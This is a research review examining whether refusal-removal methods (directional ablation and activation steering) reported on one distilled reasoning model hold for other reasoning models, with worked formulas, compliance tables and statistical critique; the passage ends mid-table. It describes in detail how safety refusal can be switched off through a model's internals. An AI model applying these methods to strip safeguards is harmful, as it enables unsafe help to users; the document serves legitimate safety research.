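# Whether jailbreak findings on one reasoning model hold for others, and how to measure variation in refusal between sampled outputs

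## Refusal, reasoning models and temperature

Refusal is when a language model declines a request, usually because an answer could help someone do harm. Developers train models to refuse, and researchers test how robust this behaviour is, partly by trying to switch it off. A jailbreak is any method that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreaks rely on the wording of the prompt, while others require access to the model itself and change the numbers it computes as it produces an answer. The best-known results on this second type come from chat models, which start their reply immediately. There is less evidence for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (CoT) before the final answer.

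In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) switched off refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open reasoning model. They ran all their experiments on that one model and write that "it remains unclear whether the observed effects generalize to other chain-of-thought models". They also used greedy decoding throughout "to ensure reproducibility". Under greedy decoding the model always emits its most likely next token, so each request yielded one output per condition. With ordinary random sampling, the model can refuse a prompt in one output and answer it in the next, and how to measure refusal when it varies like this is still an open question.

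### Where a refusal can arise

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a decoding procedure picks one token, and the model runs again with that token added to the text. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, point out that the scoring step is deterministic if the hardware and software conditions stay fixed. The deliberate randomness enters when the decoding procedure picks a token.

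A chat model's reply begins immediately after the prompt, so the choice between refusing and answering has to happen at the boundary between prompt and response. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) lists the places where it can happen in a reasoning model: the step from the prompt into the chain of thought (CoT), any point along the CoT, and the step from the CoT to the final answer. Special markers separate the CoT from the answer, but the model generates both in the same way, token by token, and each sentence of reasoning becomes part of the text that later sentences depend on.

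Reasoning models also learn to refuse in different ways, which is a reason to doubt that findings on one will hold for the rest. Yang and colleagues studied a distilled model, which its developer trained to imitate about 800,000 samples from a larger teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. The teacher's own training included a stage with a dedicated safety reward, but Yamaguchi and colleagues note that no such stage is documented for the distilled models. By contrast, OpenAI explicitly trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety policies in its CoT.

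### The refusal direction

The model represents each token in the text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Each layer takes these vectors, called activations, as input and adds to them. The last layer's activation at the final token produces the logits for the next token.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run the model on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, record an activation each time, average each group and subtract:

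r = μ(refused) − μ(answered)

The result is a vector that points from the typical activation on an answered request to the typical activation on a refused one. Studies choose the requests for the two groups slightly differently. Yang and colleagues compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compared requests the model consistently refused with requests it consistently complied with. In both cases, the refused group will tend to be more harmful, so the vector can reflect the topic of the requests as well as refusal.

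Directional ablation removes the part of an activation x that lies along r. With r rescaled to length one, the operation is

x′ = x − r(r·x)

The dot product r·x measures how far x extends along r, and the formula subtracts that much of r from x. In two dimensions, take r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 1). Then r·x = 2.6, and x′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along r. The arithmetic is the same for real activations, which contain thousands of numbers.

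Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, x′ = x + αr. A positive α pushes towards refusal and a negative one towards compliance. Steering shifts the component along r by a fixed amount, whereas ablation sets it to zero whatever its original value, so steering with a large enough α can move the activation well outside the range the model normally produces. The experimenter must also choose α, and a value that suits one model may not suit another.

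This line of work began with Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They took 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and derived a direction for each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. Ablating the direction sharply reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, including one for the physical benefits of yoga. Based on both results, they call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal.

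The removal changed little else. With it built into the weights, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 79.9 before, and 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 91.2 before. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues suggest that its questions, on subjects such as conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to ones a model might refuse.

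Although the effect appeared consistently, its size varied considerably. On 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench, removing the direction from Llama-2 7B gave a success rate of 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (standing instructions ahead of the user's message) and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% with the system prompt and 74.8% without it. So even among chat models in a single study, the same procedure could look weak or strong depending on the model and the set-up. These results all come from greedy decoding, with one output of at most 512 tokens per request. None of the 13 models tested was a reasoning model, and Arditi and colleagues warn that the findings may not generalise to models they did not test.

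Researchers have since disagreed about whether ablating one direction is enough to remove refusal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reviews the dispute ("abliteration" is a nickname for this kind of refusal removal). Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal spread over several dimensions. Joad and colleagues also found distinct directions, but steering along them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The review concludes, reasonably, that even if refusal is represented in several dimensions, an intervention may not have to remove several. If ablating one direction fails on a new model, refusal may work differently in that model, or it may have been necessary to ablate more than one direction.

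There is some evidence that models differ. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared four open models. In OLMo-3-7B, a chat model, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and barely changed the model's moral judgments. But the internal information that refusal depended on differed between model families, and in GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model of the four, the CoT could push the model toward or away from refusing.

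### Temperature, top-p and seeds

Temperature, written T, controls how random the choice of the next token is. If token i has logit z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the gaps between logits matter. Suppose that just two tokens are in play and their logits differ by 2. The likelier one then has probability 1/(1 + exp(−2/T)).

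| Temperature | Likelier token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.6 | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | about 2 in a billion |

As T approaches zero, the probability of the more likely token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software offering a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding, or something close to it, for that setting.

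Greedy decoding shows which token is most likely, but not by how much. Suppose a chat model's first token determines whether it refuses or answers a request, and at T = 1 it answers about one time in eight. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time. It would do the same if the refusal token's logit were only 0.1 higher than the answer token's, even though the model would then answer about 48% of the time at T = 1.

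*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely tokens before the draw. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest leading group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those to sum to one. Temperature affects which tokens are kept. With p = 0.95 and T = 1, both tokens in the example survive, because the likelier one has a probability of only 88.1%. At T = 0.6 the likelier token exceeds 95%, so the decoder discards the other one and the 3.4% chance of an answer becomes zero. A report that gives the temperature without the top-p value therefore doesn't fully describe how the outputs were sampled.

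A temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95 is a common choice for reasoning models. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled their four models at these values. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, also used them to evaluate the teacher model, with 4 to 64 responses per question for most tests. It had found that greedy decoding of long outputs led to more repetition and to "significant variability across different checkpoints". Greedy decoding simplifies an experiment, but DeepSeek-AI avoided it for this kind of model to get more reliable results.

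Randomness in sampling matters more as the CoT gets longer. If the logits of the top two tokens differ by 1, the second has a 16% chance of being sampled at T = 0.6, which is enough to survive the top-p cutoff. If a CoT has ten such points and each draw is independent, the chance that it follows the most likely token every time is only about 18%. Most of these choices will only affect the wording, but a few may change the direction of the reasoning, and every later token builds on what came before.

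The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is fully determined by its starting state. The seed is the number that sets that state. The same seed, model, prompt, settings and computing conditions produce the same output. A fixed seed therefore makes a result repeatable, but the result is still a single draw from the distribution and may not be typical. Using the same seed for two models does not make their outputs correspond, because the same random number can select different tokens when the probabilities differ. Even greedy decoding can vary in practice. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found that some labels still changed at temperature zero, which he attributes to numerical effects in the hardware and errors in the labelling.

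### Repetition, transfer and the single output

A jailbreak finding can hold for other models in two senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. The first is repetition, which means running the same procedure on another model, with a direction or an attack derived from that model. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this when they extracted a separate refusal direction from each of four reasoning models and ablated it there. Harmful compliance rose in all four, though less reliably than in chat models. The second is transfer, which means using something found on one model unchanged on another. Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested this by placing opening sentences from one distilled model's CoT at the start of the CoT of a second model with the same teacher, and they found broadly similar refusal outcomes.

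A jailbreak prompt can be tested directly on a second model, because any model can read any prompt. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, link successful transfer to the jailbreak's strength on the source model and to how similarly the source and target models represent text. A refusal direction is a list of numbers in one model's internal coordinates, and a second model may have vectors of another length or may use the same coordinates for something else. According to the full title of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on internal representations fail to transfer where attacks on the input succeed. A direction that does nothing in a second model is therefore no evidence that the second model lacks a refusal direction of its own. Nor does successful transfer of a prompt show that refusal has the same internal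 basis in both models.

Both kinds of test can go wrong if each prompt gets only one output. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that safety tests often sample only once, particularly in work on jailbreaks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives an example in which a jailbreak prompt's greedy output was safe but some of its sampled outputs were harmful. The example was hand-picked, so it shows that such prompts exist but not how common they are.

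If two models each answer a request in 30% of samples, the labels for one output from each will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), even though the models are equally likely to answer. When one sample is used to test whether an attack transfers, the main risk is a false negative. An attack that works on the target model in 10% of samples will fail a single trial 90% of the time, but a persistent user can try again.

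With random sampling, one output for each of several hundred prompts gives a fair estimate of the average compliance probability, the chance that a single sampled output complies, but it doesn't show how that probability varies between prompts. A rate of 30% could mean that three requests in ten always succeed, or that every request succeeds three times in ten. If two models had the same rate for these different reasons, a researcher with one output per prompt would count the second result as a replication of the first. With greedy decoding, even the average may be wrong, because the label is the same whether the margin between complying and refusing is narrow or wide, and adding more prompts doesn't correct this.

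The baseline has the same weakness. Yang and colleagues tested their interventions on 100 requests that the unmodified model refused under greedy decoding, so the starting compliance rate was zero by construction. Under random sampling, the unmodified model might answer some of those requests without steering, and crediting every answer to steering would then overstate its effect.

Reasoning models add another way to miss variation in refusal, which Yamaguchi and colleagues illustrate with a hypothetical prompt that has two possible CoTs. Every final answer that follows the first CoT is a refusal, and every final answer that follows the second complies. A researcher who draws one output sees only one of these behaviors, and drawing more final answers from the same CoT gives the same result. The variation appears only when the model generates its reasoning again from the beginning.

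## Steering experiments on one distilled reasoning model

Yamaguchi and colleagues first published their work in July 2025 as *Adversarial Manipulation of Reasoning Models Using Internal Representations*. The main analysis in that version covers only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which Yang and colleagues later steered. The comparison of four models came later. The two studies reach partly different conclusions about where refusal is located in this model, so differences in method can produce conflicting findings even when the model is the same.

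### The "caution" direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues sorted harmful requests into two groups by whether the model answered cautiously or incautiously, judging each request by a single output. They took the difference between the two groups' average activations over the first 150 tokens of the CoT and called it the caution direction. Because both groups contained only harmful requests, this direction should reflect the topic of the request less than one computed by comparing harmful with harmless requests.

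They then ablated the direction and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an evaluator that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for specific, convincing help. On requests that the unmodified model had handled cautiously, the mean score rose from 0.00 to 0.71. It reached 0.86 when they used more prompts to compute the direction and recorded activations from the CoT text alone. Ablating a direction taken from the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues had found one in chat models, gave a score of only 0.06. Intervening only while the model wrote its CoT was also enough to change the outcome. They concluded that whether this model refuses is determined during the CoT, not at the end of the prompt.

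They acknowledged that they could not tell from one model how general this was, and that sorting requests by single outputs was unreliable. When they ran the unmodified model five times on each of 116 harmful requests at a temperature of 0.6, about 17% of the outputs were harmful, so some requests put in the cautious group because of one output could have been put in the other group because of the next.

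### Six conditions on the same 100 requests

Yang and colleagues instead built their directions by contrasting 100 harmful requests that the model refused, taken from four public test sets, with 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. They recorded activations at the end of the instruction for one direction and at the end of the CoT for the other. To push the model towards compliance, they steered against the direction at one layer, at every token position. They tested this on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. A classifier judged whether each final answer complied; it had matched human labels 86% of the time on a small sample.

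The table adds a 95% Wilson interval to each of their rates. For an observed proportion p from n prompts, with z = 1.96, the interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

This interval is more reliable near 0% and 100% than the textbook "plus or minus two standard errors". It accounts only for the uncertainty from using a sample of 100 prompts.

| Reasoning in place | Steering during the answer | Compliance | 95% interval |
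|---|---|---|---|
| Original CoT | None | 0% | 0–4% |
| Original CoT | End-of-instruction direction | 39% | 30–49% |
| Original CoT | End-of-CoT direction | 43% | 34–53% |
| No CoT | End-of-instruction direction | 70% | 60–78% |
| CoT regenerated under steering | End-of-instruction direction | 94% | 88–97% |
| CoT regenerated under steering | None | 48% | 38–58% |

The model wrote the original CoT without steering and then refused. The experimenters kept that CoT fixed and had the steered model produce a new answer. The increase from 0% to 39% therefore measures the effect of steering while the old reasoning is still in the context. Repeating this with the other direction gave 43%.

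Removing the CoT raises compliance from 39% to 70% under the same end-of-instruction direction. The paper's introduction instead compares the 70% with the 43%, which comes from a different direction. Yang and colleagues infer that the CoT "actively" counteracts steering by rebuilding the refusal signal as the model generates text. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that having the old reasoning in the context makes compliance less likely. The model generated none of that reasoning under steering, so this condition doesn't show the signal being rebuilt.

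This comparison also lacks a control, because no condition removes the CoT without also steering the model, and removing the CoT might by itself change how the model answers. *SafeChain* (2025) found that R1 models were safer with their reasoning switched off than with a full CoT. If that holds here, removing the CoT alone is unlikely to explain much of the 70%. But that result is an average over other prompts, and the model had already refused these 100, so any change could only be towards compliance. Running the same prompts with no CoT and no steering would measure the effect of removing the CoT, and would take little compute.

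In the last two rows, the model reads a CoT that it wrote under steering. It complies 94% of the time if steering stays on during the answer and 48% if steering is turned off. Both CoTs come from the steered model, so the 46-point gap isolates the effect of steering while the model reads the CoT and answers. Comparing the 48% with the baseline isolates the effect of the text, because the activations are unmodified during the answer in both cases and only the wording of the CoT differs. Almost half the refusals disappear with the steered CoT, which is the study's clearest evidence that the CoT itself affects refusal.

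Leaving out the end-of-CoT direction and the condition with no CoT, the remaining four results form a two-by-two design:

| | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Original CoT | 0% | 39% |
| CoT written under steering | 48% | 94% |

Changing the text alone adds 48 points and steering alone adds 39. Doing both adds 94, and the 7-point difference from the sum of 87 is within sampling error. This fits Yang and colleagues' claim that activations and CoT each account for part of the refusal.

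These results fit less well with Yang and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models are more robust to interventions on activations. Compliance under steering was lower only when the experimenters kept the model from writing new reasoning, either by fixing the original CoT (39%) or by removing it (70%). Anyone who can steer the model can also let it write new reasoning, which raises compliance to 94%. Yang and colleagues describe this as matching what steering achieves in chat models.

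### Which differences survive

All six conditions use the same prompts, so the proper test of a difference between two conditions counts the prompts whose label changed. The study reports only totals, but these limit how many prompts can have changed in each direction.

In the least favourable arrangement for the rise from 39% to 70%, 61 prompts switched to compliance and 30 switched to refusal. The net change of 31 is then 3.2 standard errors (31/√91), which would still be hard to attribute to chance. The same worst-case calculation gives 4.0 standard errors for the rise from 70% to 94% and 6.0 for the gap between 48% and 94%.

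The difference between 39% and 43% is not statistically significant, however the outcomes on individual prompts changed between the two directions. Even if four outcomes changed, all the same way, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. So there is no evidence that the end-of-CoT direction works better than the end-of-instruction one.

These calculations assume that the experimenters fixed each intervention in advance, but they did not. Yang and colleagues plot compliance for each steering layer and report that steering has an effect of "up to" 39% and 43%, with results varying across layers. The 70% and 94% figures are also levels that compliance reaches in such plots. They don't describe using a separate set of prompts to choose a layer, so the headline rates are the best results on the test prompts themselves.

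Picking the highest of several noisy results overstates the true rate. Suppose ten layers all had a true compliance rate of 35%. With 100 prompts each and independent errors, the highest measured rate would average about 42%. The real errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same prompts, so the inflation would be smaller. It is also smaller near 100%, where there is less room for error. A few points of inflation can't produce gaps of 24 or 31 points, so the ordering of the main conditions is probably right, though the exact rates are less certain.

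Choosing a layer separately for each condition is another problem, because if the best layer with the CoT removed differs from the best layer with it fixed, the comparison changes both the layer and the CoT. Comparing the conditions at each layer would avoid this, as would choosing one layer on other prompts and using it for every condition. The study also doesn't report the steering strength, and it has no control condition that adds a random vector of the same length. Without that control, it is hard to know how many refusals would disappear under any perturbation of that size.

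### Was the baseline really zero?

A separate study casts doubt on the starting point of the steering experiments. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that inserts safety reminders into the CoT, after first measuring several models without it. They ran one of these, the same distilled 8B model, on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, also with greedy decoding. Two versions of the Llama Guard safety classifier judged 33% and 25% of the unmodified model's answers unsafe.

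JailbreakBench contains exactly 100 harmful requests, so a test set of 100 with no compliance implies that the model refused every one. The set-ups differed. Kim and colleagues compressed the model's weights to 4-bit precision to save memory, which can change outputs, and the two teams may also have used different classifiers, prompt formats or length limits. An answer can also count as unsafe without fully complying. Still, the discrepancy is large compared with the smaller effects in the study. If the unsteered model answered 25 to 33 of these requests, most of the 39% under steering with a fixed CoT could be baseline compliance, though the 94% would still be far above the baseline.

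JailbreakBench also draws some of its requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the four sources Yang and colleagues used to compute their directions. The same request, or a close variant, could therefore appear in both sets. A direction averaged over 100 requests doesn't depend heavily on any one of them, so I expect any overlap to matter less than the baseline.

### One reasoning path per request

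Greedy decoding produces only one CoT per request in each condition, so the 48% result when the unsteered model answers from steered CoTs has two possible explanations. The wording of the CoT may determine the outcome for about half the requests and have no effect on the rest, or every request may have some steered CoTs that lead to compliance and some that don't. Distinguishing between these explanations requires sampling several CoTs per request and several answers per CoT.

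The labels also don't show how large each effect is. If refusal depends on one token, steering that raises the chance of the complying token from 45% to 55% flips the greedy output, and so does steering that raises it from 1% to 99%. Steering that raises it from 1% to 45% leaves the output unchanged, although the model would now comply in nearly half of its samples. The 39% is therefore the share of requests that crossed a threshold. With random sampling, the compliance rate could be higher or lower, and the 94% could fall if some steered CoTs drifted back towards refusal.

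### What one model can establish

An experiment on one model can show that an effect is possible. If the text of the CoT changes refusals in this model without direct changes to its activations, then reasoning text can affect refusal in at least one reasoning model. Using a single model also means that differences between conditions can't come from differences in training or size.

Finding the mechanism in one model is almost no evidence of how common it is. Testing 100 prompts reduces the uncertainty about this model, but the sample still contains only one model. If only one reasoning model in twenty had the mechanism, a researcher who picked a model at random would still find it 5% of the time. In practice, researchers favour small open models that fit on their hardware, and these may refuse less firmly than others. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the stricter classifier rated 67% of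 the distilled 8B model's answers safe, compared with 93% for QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from another developer.

The two steering studies used the same model but got different results from directions taken at the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues' direction barely worked, while Yang and colleagues' produced 94% compliance once the model could rewrite its CoT. One study ablated its direction and the other steered with it, and they scored the answers differently. The choice of contrast groups may matter most, because a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests could work by making a request look harmless, without acting on refusal directly.

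Work on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger reasoning model, makes that explanation plausible. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* identifies three separable directions in that model: one for harmfulness before any deliberation, one for a mismatch between the prompt and the CoT, and one for refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction shifted behaviour smoothly, but damaged the model's abilities at high strength. The refusal direction separated the two kinds of request best, but steering along it didn't control behaviour reliably. This study also covers only one model, so it can't show whether the distilled 8B model has the same three directions.

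Evidence from four other models suggests that the CoT plays a smaller role. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) trained a simple classifier on the activation at the first token of the CoT to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. When given one request that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier rated the first as more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The paper also sampled 32 outputs per request with reasoning on and 32 with it off, and compared the majority labels. Between 70% and 97% of requests kept the same label. Where labels changed, reasoning tended to make three of the models more compliant and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse.

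These results are compatible with the 48% from the distilled model. Ri and colleagues studied reasoning that each model produced naturally, whereas Yang and colleagues used steering to produce reasoning the model would not otherwise have written. The model's state at the end of the prompt may largely determine whether the CoT moves toward refusal or compliance, and the CoT may then shape the answer accordingly. In that case, the outcome would be predictable early on, and replacing the CoT would still change it. But the direction of the effect differed among the four models, so a finding that reasoning strengthens refusal in one model does not reliably predict its effect in another.

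## The same intervention repeated on other models

The later version of the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues repeats the single-model work most directly, ablating refusal directions in four reasoning models. Three of the models learned to reason by distillation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B have different base models but the same teacher, and Qwen3-8B was trained to imitate a larger Qwen3 model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, was trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the outputs that receive a high reward.

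### Two directions in each of four models

Yamaguchi and colleagues took 1,946 harmful and borderline requests from five public test sets. For each request, each model wrote five CoTs and then five answers for each CoT, giving 25 outputs. The researchers set aside a quarter of the requests (487) for testing. From the rest, they selected, separately for each model, the requests it consistently refused and those it consistently answered. A request counted as consistently refused if at least 80% of the model's outputs scored below 0.2 on StrongREJECT, and as consistently answered if at least 80% scored above 0.8. Their first version used the same 0-to-1 scale. The new filter fixes one of that version's main weaknesses, which was sorting requests by a single output.

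The experimenters computed two directions for each model, one from the formatting tokens between the end of the request and the start of the CoT, and the other from an average over the whole CoT. They then ablated each direction at every layer and token position, so the two conditions differ in which tokens the direction came from.

The table gives the share of the 487 test prompts that each model refused. A prompt counts as refused if its outputs have a mean score below 0.4.

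| Model | Before | CoT direction ablated | End-of-prompt direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

The finding repeats well by this measure. Relative to each model's starting point, ablating the CoT direction removed 87% to 99% of refusals, and ablating the end-of-prompt direction removed 74% to 93%. GPT-OSS-20B refused far more than the others at first and ended up in the same range. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layer for each direction by trying candidates on a small part of the test prompts, which slightly inflates the results, but not enough to matter for reductions this large.

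In the distilled Llama model, the end-of-prompt direction is clearly the weaker of the two, but in the other three models the two directions work about equally well. In single-model work in 2025, Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded from the gap that the distilled Llama model settles on refusal during the CoT. A researcher who had studied only that model could easily have mistaken the gap for a property of reasoning models in general. The results for the other three models show only that a usable direction can be found at the end of the prompt. They don't show that those models decide there, because the ablation also acted throughout the CoT.

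*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a fifth reasoning model, Qwen3-14B. Ablating a refusal direction raised the attack success rate on harmful requests from JailbreakBench from 11% to 91%.

### The prompts that every model refuses

Yamaguchi and colleagues also report results for 24 test prompts that all four unmodified models always refused. For these prompts they give the mean StrongREJECT score instead of a refusal rate, and the intervention looks much less effective. The table also shows how many outputs did not finish within the token limit; these count as zero.

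| Model | CoT direction: mean score | Unfinished | End-of-prompt direction: mean score | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Llama-8B | 0.89 | 2.6% | 0.29 | 1.2% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.71 | 2.4% | 0.82 | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 2.7% | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.52 | 4.1% | 0.56 | 39.9% |

Part of the contrast comes from the prompts. The 487 include many borderline requests, where a small effect may be enough to change the response. The 24 are probably more flagrant than most, because even the two DeepSeek distillations always refused them, and those models refused only 30% and 39% of the full set.

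The 0.4 threshold explains more of it. Suppose that after ablation a model refuses a prompt in 12 of 25 outputs and complies fully in 13. The mean score is 0.52, so the prompt counts as no longer refused, even though the model still refuses it nearly half the time. The refusal rates in the first table would be the same if the model complied every time. GPT-OSS-20B can therefore drop to a 3.5% refusal rate on the full set while scoring only 0.52 on the hardest prompts.

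The threshold also hides broken outputs. When Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the end-of-prompt direction in GPT-OSS-20B, about 40% of its outputs never finished, and some of its CoTs looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. Almost all of the outputs that did finish complied, since dividing the mean of 0.56 by the 60% that finished gives an average of about 0.94. A prompt with this mix still averages well above 0.4, so the first table records a success. With the CoT direction, the same calculation gives only about 0.54 for the finished outputs. Ablating that direction leaves the model working but removes only roughly half of its resistance to these prompts, so the two directions have similar overall averages, 0.52 and 0.56, despite very different outcomes.

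With only 24 prompts, small gaps could easily be due to chance. In the worst case, all 25 outputs to a given prompt would get the same score and carry no more information than one, making the standard error of each GPT-OSS average about 0.1. The gap between 0.29 and 0.89 in the distilled Llama model would still be more than five standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain that difference between directions.

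### Is ablation less effective than in chat models?

Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models and does more damage to other abilities. To measure the damage, they ablated the CoT direction and tested the models on hard problems in competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and mixed reasoning (BBEH Mini). Scores fell in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. Arditi and colleagues, by contrast, found that Llama-3 70B lost less than half a point on a multiple-choice exam and school mathematics.

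The larger losses, however, could come from differences between the tests as much as from differences between the models. A hard competition problem can take thousands of tokens of reasoning, so a slight disturbance at every token has many more chances to derail it than in a multiple-choice question, which may need only a one-letter answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't ablate a chat model and give it the same hard problems, so the two explanations can't be separated.

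The claim about reliability has the same gap, because no chat model went through their pipeline. Chat models also vary widely. Reblitz-Richardson edited a refusal direction out of three chat models and tested them on held-out harmful requests. Refusals fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3-7B and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 90% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model's accuracy on moral judgment questions also dropped from 75% to 60%, while random edits of the same size left it almost unchanged. So incomplete removal and side effects occur in chat models too. The four-model study shows that ablation weakens refusal in all four reasoning models, but not whether they resist ablation more than a typical chat model would.

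### The disagreement over GPT-OSS-20B

Reblitz-Richardson also tried ablation on GPT-OSS-20B and, contrary to Yamaguchi and colleagues, concluded that no single direction removes refusal in this model. Ablating a direction from the end of the prompt turned 4% of held-out refusals into coherent answers, and ablating one from the last token of the CoT turned none. Ablating a direction averaged over the CoT removed refusal in 88% of cases, but only by making the output incoherent, and Reblitz-Richardson's filter excludes such outputs.

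The coherence filter can't account for the end-of-prompt results, though it is an obvious possible explanation because Yamaguchi and colleagues counted broken outputs as zeros and then applied a threshold that could hide them. If the filter removed every unfinished output from the four-model study, close to 60% of all outputs to the hardest prompts would remain, and nearly all of those complied, so the result would still be far from 4%.

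It also doesn't account for the CoT results. The low rate of unfinished outputs (4.1%) doesn't prove that the text made sense, because an output can finish and still be gibberish. But StrongREJECT treats an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, so gibberish would have pulled the average far below 0.52. Unless the judge, GPT-OSS-20B itself, was badly wrong, ablating the CoT direction produced a good deal of coherent compliance in one study and none in the other.

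The studies also counted refusals differently. Yamaguchi and colleagues report the share of prompts refused, judging each prompt by its average over many outputs, whereas Reblitz-Richardson reports the share of refusals that flipped. Counting by prompt makes ablation look more complete, but the mean scores on the 24 prompts avoid this problem and still show substantial compliance. The choice of test prompts could also matter, because borderline requests could inflate the results on the 487 prompts. But to explain the whole gap, Reblitz-Richardson's requests would have to be much harder to get models to comply with than the 24 prompts, which four models always refused.

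That leaves the intervention itself, where at least three differences could matter:

- **The requests behind the direction.** Yamaguchi and colleagues took both groups from harmful and borderline requests, while Reblitz-Richardson describes a contrast of harmful with harmless ones, so topic may have shaped that direction more. On the other hand, GPT-OSS-20B refuses so much that Yamaguchi and colleagues had few answered requests to work with. If it refused 93.4% of the roughly 1,460 training requests as well, fewer than 100 were left for the other group.
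- **The search for a layer.** Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for a layer whose direction gave high compliance and also left the outputs coherent and complete. A less thorough search could settle on a direction that removes refusal by wrecking the text.
- **The extent of the removal.** Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated at every layer. For the three chat models, Reblitz-Richardson edited the weights at one layer. If the GPT-OSS test followed the same recipe, the model had many other layers in which to restore the signal.

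Another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments shows how much the method of removal can matter. Editing the refusal direction out of OLMo-3-7B's weights eliminated its refusals. Removing a refusal direction from the output of one layer while the model ran instead raised the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 62% to 78%, with 17 switching from refusal to compliance and 33 switching the other way. The text stayed coherent, and five random directions changed no outcomes. A researcher who had tried only the second method might have concluded that OLMo-3-7B has no removable refusal direction.

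The GPT-OSS results therefore most likely differ because the experimenters used different directions or removed them differently, with scoring playing a smaller part. The positive result should count for more in judging whether removing a single direction can eliminate much of the model's refusal, because three failed directions can't rule out a fourth that works. But the result is fragile, since reasonable variants of the procedure did not reproduce it. To identify the cause, each team could remove its directions using the other's procedure and score the outputs both ways.

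### One direction or several

When ablating one direction fails, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check the prompts before concluding that the model represents refusal in several directions. The researchers studied 11 kinds of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes, and others concerned requests that were incomplete, needed abilities the model lacked or treated it as a person. For each kind, they computed a direction from 32 requests that call for a refusal and 32 benign ones.

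The directions differed considerably, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Joad and colleagues then ablated each direction and measured the share of originally refused requests, of all kinds, that the model no longer refused. They also built one direction from a mixture of all 11 kinds.

| Source of the direction | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
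|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of refusal (lowest to highest) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| Mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

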